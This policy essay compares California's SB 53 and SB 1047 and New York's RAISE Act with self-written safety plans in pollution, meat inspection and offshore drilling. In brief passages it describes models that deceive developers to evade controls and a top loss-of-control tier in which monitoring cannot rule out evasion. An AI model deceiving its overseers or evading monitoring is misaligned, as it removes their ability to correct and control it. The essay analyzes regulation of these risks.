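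SB 1047's supporters had also lost much of that power. After a change that Anthropic requested, the final bill would have let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because the state can seek a penalty against a company that breaks its protocol even if the breach causes no harm.

### The argument that even this is too much

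Some critics would object to that last feature. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm," and called it a compliance minefield without clear standards, according to Albergotti. The alternative would be to wait for harm and then make the company pay, which is reasonable when the company can pay for the harm but makes less sense for incidents that kill more than fifty people. The complaint that companies won't know what the state expects of them is more persuasive. ARI makes a version of it too, though its worry is that the state expects too little.

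OpenAI warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation," referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That law seemed only to require developers to avoid harming the environment, but in Albergotti's account, it eventually made it hard for the state to build much of anything without long legal battles.

The comparison isn't very close. Much of CEQA's power to delay projects comes from lawsuits that the projects' opponents can bring, while only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and a company doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. But Albergotti describes AI companies as worried mainly about what would come next, and the critics had a point there. Illinois passed a law that added yearly outside audits within ten months of Newsom signing SB 53, though a legislator who favors audits won't see this as a warning.

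The paperwork probably isn't a large burden for companies of this size. One participant in the Harvard workshop guessed that the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents took up close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. That rule covers more than 15,000 facilities, so managers would spend an average of less than seven hours a year on it at each one. Even if the guess is far too low, an AI company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford the paperwork. If these laws become expensive, the more likely reason is that a company has to delay a valuable product.

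### Pollution plans in fourteen states

During the 1990s, fourteen states required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. These laws allow the most careful test of whether self-written plans change what companies do, because factories in those states can be compared with factories in the others.

Massachusetts's results alone are not enough to establish that its law worked. Coglianese and Lazer report the state's claims that its firms used 41% less of the toxic chemicals in question in 1999 than in 1990, and that toxic emissions fell by 87%. But several other New England states without a comparable program also reduced their emissions faster than the national average. Something else, such as the decline of an industry or stricter federal rules, could have reduced emissions across the region.

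Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those that had to write plans with those that didn't. The plants that had to write plans reduced their total toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals per facility.

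Plants reported the underlying figures themselves to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. They had to report a chemical only if they handled more than a certain amount of it, so a plant that fell just below the threshold could stop reporting, and its remaining pollution would disappear from the data. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the research project behind Bennear's study, estimated that this effect might account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

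Bennear's comparison should remove some of this distortion, since plants in every state reported to the same database. Some may remain, because a plant that has to write a plan has an extra reason to get below the threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper on pollution prevention programs, argues that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

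The improvement may not have lasted. The National Academies, citing Bennear's study among others, concluded that the effect of such laws on behavior can be difficult to sustain. A first plan makes managers look at problems they had ignored, and they fix the easy ones. After that, at least some firms treat the yearly plan as a form to fill in. Legislators shouldn't assume that good results in the first year of SB 53 will last.

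The plans worked even though Massachusetts, for example, didn't require firms to carry them out. This is probably because many of the changes paid for themselves, as when a factory that wastes less solvent can buy less of it. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found through planning.

Some AI safeguards also pay for themselves, such as security that keeps competitors from stealing a model, but others don't, such as a delayed release or a filter that drives customers away. Many participants in the Harvard workshop thought that the largest environmental gains required big investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that any planning requirement could produce those by itself. This is probably the most important limit on what the pollution laws can teach about AI. They show that a planning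 requirement can get companies to take cheap, useful measures, but addressing the worst AI risks may require expensive ones.

Other programs that focus on how companies manage themselves have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash report a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers demanded it. Managers at those facilities claimed more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without them, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. Coglianese and Nash conclude that these strategies deserve serious consideration but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

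### Meat plants and Salmonella tests

For most of the twentieth century, federal inspectors judged meat by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that doesn't detect bacteria. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write the hazard plans described in the previous section. Unlike California, it also set its own limits on Salmonella and tested products against them. Plants could choose how to keep their meat clean, but the tests might reveal that a plan was inadequate.

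According to Coglianese and Lazer, Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common after the change, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from the seven main bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons with no unregulated plants as a control group, so other changes in farming, cooking or medicine could account for part of the improvement.

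The plans themselves were often bad. In 2000 and 2001 the department closely examined 47 plants, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations at 44 of them. Forty-two plants hadn't properly analyzed their hazards, which is the first step in making a plan and the basis for the rest of it.

The department already had inspectors in every plant, so better access wouldn't have solved this. The inspectors had been trained for poke and sniff inspections. They could check whether a plant was following its plan, but most lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan made sense. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for.

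The FDA, which oversees fish processors, had a harder time. It visited each plant about once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the requirement took effect, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply with it.

Contamination may have fallen despite so many meat plants having deficient plans because even a poor plan made managers pay attention, or perhaps the 47 plants were unusually bad. The government's tests may also have reduced contamination more than the plans did, since a plant that fails a Salmonella test has to find out why, whatever its plan contains. The available figures can't separate these explanations, and they aren't evidence that self-written plans reduce contamination without outside tests, the arrangement SB 53 most resembles.

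In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department's Salmonella limits exceeded its authority, because the tests partly measured bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. A legislature that wants an agency to back up company plans with its own tests should explicitly give it that power, and should consider who can control what the tests measure. An AI developer could raise the same objection if the state penalized it for what a customer had done to its model.

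### Offshore drilling and Deepwater Horizon

Regulators have something to test every day at a meat plant. Offshore drilling is more like frontier AI, in that the worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes.

On April 20, 2010, a well that the oil company BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The year before, the federal agency then in charge of offshore drilling had approved BP's plan for responding to spills in the Gulf. The plan listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife to protect. It also named as an expert a scientist who had died several years earlier. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Ed Markey pointed out that three other large oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses.

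The pollution and meat programs may suggest that somebody should approve a plan before it takes effect. BP's case shows that approval alone isn't enough, because an official can approve a plan without reading it carefully, and competitors can settle on the same poor text even when a regulator is supposed to stop them. The case is limited as evidence because BP's plan was for cleaning up oil. A better plan might have reduced the damage, but it wouldn't have prevented the blowout.

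Before the disaster, American offshore regulators mostly enforced specific technical requirements, and companies could choose whether to adopt a broader safety management system. The government made such systems mandatory later in 2010. According to the National Academies, each operator has to analyze its risks and write down how it will manage them, but it doesn't need approval before it starts. An independent auditor has to examine the system within two years and every three years after that.

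The auditors partly make up for a lack of government staff. As of the 2018 study, the American regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They carried out over 20,000 inspections a year, often several in a day, using checklists. A checklist can show whether a rig has the right valve, but not whether a company understands its own risks. The regulator has struggled to hire people who can judge that, and it still needs some of them to judge the auditors.

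In Britain and Norway, by contrast, an operator must convince the regulator that its safety plan rests on rigorous analysis before it can begin work. The two countries together have fewer than 500 offshore facilities, and their regulators have relatively large staffs with experience in the industry, who read the plans closely and often help to improve them. British inspectors then spend days on a facility, talking to workers and watching what they do. This approval process is far more demanding than the one BP's spill plan went through. It also requires a lot of trust between regulators and companies, and the National Academies doubt that it would fit easily with American rules that restrict private dealings between agencies and industry.

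Nobody seems able to tell which approach prevents more disasters. Major accidents are so rare that a change in their number over a few years means little. Many drilling contractors also work in several countries, so a firm that already had a safety system for Britain may not have changed anything when the United States required one. Ordinary injuries are more common, but they are a poor measure of the risk of disaster. The National Academies warn that a company can reduce falls and helicopter accidents without doing much about the causes of explosions.

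Figures from the chemical industry have a similar weakness. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997 as evidence in favor of the federal rules on chemical accidents. But those two rules date from 1992 and 1996, so part of the decline may have come before either could have had an effect.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

In theory, frontier AI is a good candidate for self-written plans, as the previous section explained. Stavins and Miller describe a model that favors this kind of regulation when ordinary rules would require the agency to gather a lot of information and when nobody is sure how large the risk is, and both are true of frontier AI.

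But this is a claim about which kind of regulation is likely to be cheaper for a given reduction in risk. Self-written plans can be the best available tool for a risk that nobody can measure and still do little to reduce it. The evidence that such plans work comes mostly from programs in which somebody *could* measure the result:

| Program | Could regulators measure the result? | How often did they learn something? | Could inspectors judge the plans? | Outcome |
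|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution plans | Partly, from plants' own reports | Every year | It varied; Massachusetts used certified planners | Releases fell more than elsewhere, but the effect may have faded |
| Meat and poultry plans | Yes, by testing for bacteria | Regularly | Mostly not | Less Salmonella, for uncertain reasons |
| American offshore plans since 2010 | Not for major disasters | Rarely | Few could, so auditors help | Unknown |
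| AI protocols under SB 53 | Only with disputed tests | Often for cyberattacks, hardly ever for biological attacks | The law provides no inspectors | Too early to know |

The meat program suggests that regulation can work with weak inspectors if the regulator has a good test, because the test can catch what the inspectors miss. Without a test, someone has to read a plan and recognize that it won't work. Good inspectors therefore matter most for the risks that are hardest to measure. This is a problem for SB 53, which has neither inspectors nor a government test.

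**Measurable results.** Companies can measure some of what their models do, but people disagree about what the measurements mean. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was inconclusive. A safety test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and a user who tries harder than the testers did may get more out of the model.

Limits set by the state and based on tests could create two further problems. The National Academies describe a "streetlight effect," in which regulators measure whatever is easy to measure, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. For example, it is much easier to count how many dangerous questions a model refuses to answer than to know whether the answers it does give would help someone build a weapon. Companies may also learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

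**The frequency of feedback** varies a great deal from one AI risk to another. ARI notes that in 2025 alone, multiple companies found people using their models for cyberattacks. A developer can learn from each case which safeguards failed, and a regulator that receives enough reports can see whether safety is improving. But for biological weapons and models that escape human control, the first instance of the harm the law is meant to prevent may kill a large number of people.

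The National Academies recommend collecting data on near misses, which are more common than disasters and may reveal the same weaknesses. The American offshore regulator has set up a confidential system to do this. SB 53's incident reports could serve a similar purpose if they cover enough events in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* cautions, however, that near misses may not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to serve as a legal standard, although they can help regulators see whether a rule is having any effect.

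**Capable inspectors.** Frontier AI has one advantage here, because there are so few companies that a small expert team could know each one well, much as the British and Norwegian regulators know theirs.

Hiring that team would be the difficult part. The federal pipeline regulator has trouble recruiting and keeping qualified people, partly because private companies pay more, and the pay gap is surely wider in AI. Auditing even a few companies can also take a long time. Canada's energy regulator reported that with its existing staff it could need almost a year to audit one operator's management systems. An AI company may release several models in that time.

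Whether self-written protocols are enough may therefore depend on the risk. For cyberattacks, a legislator could copy the meat rules, leaving the safeguards to the company while the state tests the results and collects reports of failures. The tests would be imperfect, but real attacks would show fairly soon where they had gone wrong. For biological weapons and loss of control, the North Sea is probably a better guide, because its regulator relies mainly on staff who understand a plan well enough to reject it. California was able to adopt SB 53 without building up such a staff. A state that wanted to do more would have to start hiring years before it could expect to judge the protocols well.

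## Drafting the law: what the statute fixes and what it leaves to the company

A legislature that lets companies write their own safety protocols still has to decide which companies must write one, what it must contain, whether a minimum level of safety applies whatever the protocol says, and what counts as a breach. California and New York have each answered these questions twice, and on the whole each asked less of the companies the second time.

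California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later, the legislature passed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Before the act took effect, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced its entire text, and much of the new text matches SB 53 word for word.

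### Which companies and dangers the law covers

All four texts start from the same amount of training computation, 10^26 operations. They differ in what they add to it:

| Text | Money test | Models built from other models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The computation for the model cost more than $100 million | Covered if further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |
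| RAISE Act, 2025 version | The same, and the developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models | Covered if the model learned from a frontier model's output and its computation cost more than $5 million |
| SB 53 | For the full duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The developer's later training of an existing model counts toward the 10^26 |
| RAISE Act, final version | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

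SB 1047 and the first New York law covered companies based on their spending, while the laws that replaced them use revenue. A startup could raise several billion dollars, spend $400 million on training a model and have almost no sales. The older texts would have required it to write a protocol, but SB 53 requires only a basic report on the model and reports of serious incidents. The revenue threshold, meant to spare small startups, was $100 million in July 2025. By September it had risen to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. A company's revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous its model is, though there may not be many rich companies with few customers.

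New York's $5 million rule dealt with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model can keep much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Neither final law mentions distillation, and a protocol only has to cover a company's frontier models. So even a large developer could apparently leave a distilled model out of its protocol if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

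SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. Under the enacted law, a state department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

Both final laws leave out companies that only use other companies' models. In New York, this exclusion covers firms that license or host a model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

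The drafter also has to decide which dangers count. SB 1047 listed several kinds of "critical harm," such as attacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks has no such catch-all, and it got shorter during drafting. The July version covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack," according to the same committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted version leaves out help for human hackers and dangers from information the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

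Some of the changes broadened the law. The casualty threshold in SB 53 fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act counted harm done by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, "probable consequence" of those activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final act dropped this test. Its only causal test, like SB 53's, is whether the developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the harm.

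### The ten required topics

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The duty to comply seems to have been added late, since the committee's July analysis and the official digest at the top of the enacted law list only duties to write, implement and publish. A duty to implement a protocol might have made it binding anyway, but "comply with" leaves a company less room to argue otherwise.

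The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of ten topics, which now appear in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The right-hand column below shows how little an invented company might write about them:

| Required topic | An almost empty answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | We review published standards and adopt those we consider suitable. |
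| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | A model crosses our threshold when our chief executive concludes that it could pose such a risk. |
| 3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments | We apply the safeguards we consider appropriate. |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | The chief executive considers both before deciding. |
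| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | We use outside evaluators where we think they would help. |
| 6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a changed model needs a new report | We update the framework, and report on changed models, when we see a need. |
| 7. Securing the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and tampering | We choose security measures in light of the threats we perceive. |
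| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Staff tell management about possible incidents, and management decides what to do. |
| 9. Governing the company so that it carries out these processes | The chief executive is responsible for this framework. |
| 10. Managing risks from internal use of models, including models that get around oversight | We treat internal use in the same way. |

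The "describe how" wording requires a company to address a topic but lets the company decide what to do about it. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and has developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Given the word "whether", a company might satisfy the fifth topic, for example, by stating truthfully that it doesn't use outside evaluators.

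The word "how" requires a company to describe a method, so writing only that it takes security seriously isn't enough. But the method can be as minimal as leaving the decision to the chief executive.

It is also less clear what it means to comply with a description than with a rule. Suppose a framework states that the company "generally" tests a model for several weeks before releasing it. If the company then releases one after three days of testing, it can reply that it never promised to test every model for that long. SB 1047 avoided some of this problem by counting a document as a safety protocol only if it specified that the developer had to comply with it to train a model, operate it or give outsiders access.

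SB 1047 also required a protocol to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The New York State Senate's first draft of the RAISE Act contained a similar clause, but the version that passed in June 2025 didn't. The July draft of California's SB 53 would at least have required companies to describe their practices in specific detail, but the enacted law dropped that too.

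Of the safeguards that either state gave up, this one probably demanded the least of the state, which wouldn't have needed to know anything about AI safety or set any standard. The invented company could still have chosen weak safeguards, but it would have had to describe them precisely enough for somebody to check. The usual argument for flexibility, that companies know better than legislators which measures work, doesn't justify letting them describe those measures vaguely. Two stronger objections to the clause are that precise descriptions of security could help attackers, although the law could let companies keep those parts secret, and that a company that must be precise may promise less.

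The final RAISE Act restores some of the lost precision. It covers the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

### Whether a safety floor stands behind the protocol

The largest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is in what they require outside the protocol. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, which in negligence law means roughly what a careful person would do in the same position. The protections in a protocol had to meet that duty. The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers had to be able to shut their models down.

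SB 1047 also told courts to consider four things when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A court could have faulted a company for having the weakest protocol in the industry, but if every company had promised little, the comparison would have helped them all.

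An earlier version of the bill, from June 2024, was stricter. It required a protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that had worked hard but still couldn't tell whether its model was safe might have shown reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. This would have come close to a rule of prior approval, with a private auditor in place of a state agency, though the committee insisted that it wasn't a "state-sponsored licensing regime." By August, the bill had the weaker standard of reasonable care, and a yearly audit had replaced the certificate.

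In his veto message, which both of the committee's 2025 analyses quote, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. SB 53 addresses only the second objection. It still selects models by the computation used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but it sets no standard for how safe they must be.

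New York's 2025 version also set a minimum standard. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk. The final act contains neither rule. In both final laws, all that remains of such a standard is a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care." The finding may help a court interpret the law, but it doesn't impose a duty on companies.

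Companies reasonably objected to these floors, because nobody can be sure in advance how much risk a court will call unreasonable. But even a vague floor still applies when a company's protocol contains nothing of value.

### What the company may keep secret

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

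A redaction can hide a protocol's most important promise. A company might disclose that it withholds any model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological knowledge, but black out the level. It would still have to obey the limit, but readers couldn't tell whether it had. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted protocol on request, and New York's 2025 version had a similar rule. The final laws give no such right, so the state would presumably have to obtain the document through an investigation or a lawsuit.

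SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The final laws require summaries of risk assessments and their results. A summary gives the company's conclusion but may not let another scientist check it.

SB 53 lost some of its publication duties too. The July draft would have required a company to publish its reasons for releasing a model despite a catastrophic risk, and its assessments of the risks from models it used internally. Now the company sends summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. It sends them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, the state office has to agree to any other schedule, which is one of the few decisions in either law that a company can't make alone.

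### How a company changes its protocol

Both final laws require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Giving a company 30 days to publish a change leaves it unclear which version of the framework applies in the meantime. Suppose a framework promises two weeks of testing before each release. On Monday the company deletes the promise, on Tuesday it releases a model after three days of testing, and four weeks later it publishes the new framework. Whether it broke the law depends on which version was "its own frontier AI framework" on Tuesday. The attorney general could argue that the law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so the old promise still applied. The company could reply that a change can take effect before publication, since the law allows 30 days to publish it. A drafter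 could settle this by adding a sentence saying that no change takes effect until the company publishes it.

The law sets no standard for the justification. A company could write that its competitors test for only three days, and it would meet its duty as long as this was true and not misleading. SB 1047 didn't require a justification, but it did require each protocol to describe in detail how the developer could modify it. More importantly, a developer that weakened its protocol would still have owed reasonable care.

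### Which acts break the law

SB 53 punishes a large developer for any of four things:

- not publishing or sending the state a "compliant document" that the law requires
- making a prohibited false statement
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not complying with its own framework

New York's final act has the same list. Each law's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so neither sets a fine for a smaller developer that doesn't publish its basic report or report an incident.

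**False statements.** No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law.

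The July draft of SB 53 had no such exception, so adding it weakened California's rule. The same words made New York's rule stricter in one way, because the 2025 version had prohibited false or misleading statements only if a company made them *knowingly*. But that version also covered misleading omissions, which the final act doesn't mention.

**Incidents.** The July draft of SB 53 counted unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the enacted law counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model that could help make a biological weapon, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report the theft unless someone was killed or injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic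 risk. This definition is poor for learning from near misses. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act would both have required a report of the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act uses California's narrower definition, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The maximum fine under SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in the Assembly. New York also cut its maximum fines by nine tenths. The cap for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and the cap for each later one is $3 million instead of $30 million. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have capped the fine at 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and for later ones at 30%. The bill mostly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so those caps would usually have been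 at least about $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047 allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It listed court orders separately, without that condition, so the attorney general could apparently have asked a judge to stop a violation before it met the condition for a fine. The 2025 RAISE Act also provided for such orders. The penalty clauses of the two final laws mention only monetary penalties.

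**Audits.** SB 53 doesn't require audits, though older summaries can give the impression that it does. In July 2025, the Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies were following their own protocols. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The September amendments removed the requirement, and the enacted law mentions third parties only as a topic for companies to cover in their frameworks and reports. The committee's July analysis also attributes an audit requirement to New York's RAISE Act, but the version that New York's legislature passed in June had none, and the final act has none either.

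### New York's power to make rules

The final RAISE Act drops most of what distinguished the 2025 version from SB 53, but it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that has no equivalent in California. Large developers fund the office, and the department sets each one's share. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing the required disclosure statement.

The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed." The act also lets the office consider new requirements for what companies must report to it or publish. The act's examples are information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of companies' frameworks.

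The office could probably use this power to improve weak protocols somewhat. For example, it might decide that a company has described its thresholds "in detail" only if it names the tests it uses and the scores that trigger safeguards. This would restore much of SB 1047's clause about checkable requirements.

The office would find it much harder to require a particular safeguard or to decide that a certain level of risk is too high. A company would argue that such a rule doesn't implement the act, because the 2025 version banned unreasonable risk and the legislature repealed that ban. The act also doesn't allow the office to reject a disclosure statement because the company's framework is weak. So the office could use its rulemaking power to move New York some way from the pure model, toward more precise promises and better information, but it probably can't judge whether a protocol is good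 enough.

### An almost empty protocol under each law

The invented company's framework covers all ten topics but commits the company to almost nothing. A one-page framework like this would probably be unlawful under every text except SB 53.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had an easy case. The framework doesn't specify protections that would amount to reasonable care. It has no testing procedure and no conditions for shutting a model down, and a third party couldn't tell whether the company had followed it. Even a company that met the law's requirements for its framework would have been barred from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

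The 2025 RAISE Act would have led to the same result in a different way. It defined a safety protocol as a document that describes "reasonable protections and procedures" and explains in detail how the developer tests for unreasonable risk. The invented company's document does neither, so the company would legally have had no protocol and couldn't have deployed a frontier model.

Under SB 53 the framework is probably lawful, though the attorney general could argue otherwise. The law's definition of a framework calls for technical as well as organizational protocols, and a page that refers everything to the chief executive contains very little that is technical. Courts must also interpret the law liberally, in line with its purposes. But the company could point out that the legislature considered a text that required specific detail before enacting one that didn't, and that its own committee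 explained that the bill set no particular standards. A court that considered this history would find it hard to read such standards into the law.

The final RAISE Act would probably make the one-page version unlawful, because one sentence on each topic isn't a detailed description. The company could comply without promising anything more. It could write twenty pages about which executives sit on its risk committee, how often they meet, what kinds of evidence they read and how they record their decisions, and still leave every decision to their judgment. A court would probably accept that as a detailed description of how the company handles the topic.

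Still, the longer document would expose the company to more legal risk. If the company writes that the committee reads the results of every biological weapons test before a release, and the committee approves a model without reading them, the company has broken its own framework. A company that publishes the same document for both states would have to follow it in California too, so New York's requirement of detail could give California's attorney general more promises to enforce, though mostly about procedure.

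Even the one-page version would restrict the company a little. If its chief executive released a model without considering the risk assessments at all, that would be a breach. If the company told customers that strict safety limits governed every release, the state could also argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The free speech challenge

If a statute requires companies to publish their safety protocols, a company will probably argue that the requirement violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, within limits. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make companies express opinions on disputed subjects.

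Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California illustrate the danger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. Both were preliminary rulings that the challengers were likely to win. The court treated the *NetChoice* reports as compelled speech even though they went to the state and not to the public, so making AI protocols confidential wouldn't necessarily help.

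Much of what SB 53 requires companies to disclose is plainly factual, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. The assessments of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because a company could argue that experts disagree about whether AI models pose such risks at all, and that the state is making it discuss its own product in those terms.

California has some good replies. The 2024 cases concerned companies' opinions about other people's speech, whereas SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a company's own product. The company also chooses its own thresholds and may state that it considers the risk negligible. The redaction rule and the good-faith exception reduce the burden further. These arguments may well succeed, but the two 2024 decisions make the outcome uncertain. A challenge in New York would go to a different appeals court, which doesn't have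 to follow those decisions.

The federal government might also challenge these laws on other grounds. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a White House executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits.

The free speech problem is partly a result of dropping the safety floor. A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk regulates conduct, and courts usually give states more freedom to do that than to compel speech. AI companies might argue that a model's output is itself speech, but they would first have to persuade a court. SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047 would have been, but it relies more on requiring companies to publish information.

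## Writing and revising the protocol: how specific companies make their promises

California and New York leave almost all of a protocol's wording to the company, so what either state can enforce depends on how the company writes individual sentences. A promise is easiest for outsiders to check when it specifies a trigger, a test for whether the trigger has occurred, an action the company must then take, a deadline for that action, and a person responsible for it.

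METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template companies are free to copy, includes a promise with most of these parts. The trigger is a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The test is whether the model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of any customer who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

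Leaving out any of the parts gives the company more freedom. If the protocol names no test, the company can deny that the trigger has occurred. If it names no action, almost any safeguard will satisfy it, and if it sets no deadline, the company can add the safeguard after the release. Naming a responsible person gives investigators someone to question, and gives that person a reason to look for problems beforehand.

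A promise that outsiders can check can still be weak. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had published a number, but the promise left room to argue about which models it covered. The limit was also lax, since a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed despite lying 49% of the time.

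### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's legally binding protocol covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also counts serious injuries toward the 50. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention injuries, although its wording allows for other severe harms.

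For three of the four risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. In biology, a model in the lowest tier offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. A model in the middle tier can help a novice make a known threat. A model in the highest tier can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process without a human. The top tier for loss of control covers a model that outperforms leading experts, works alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory," but describes them fairly concretely.

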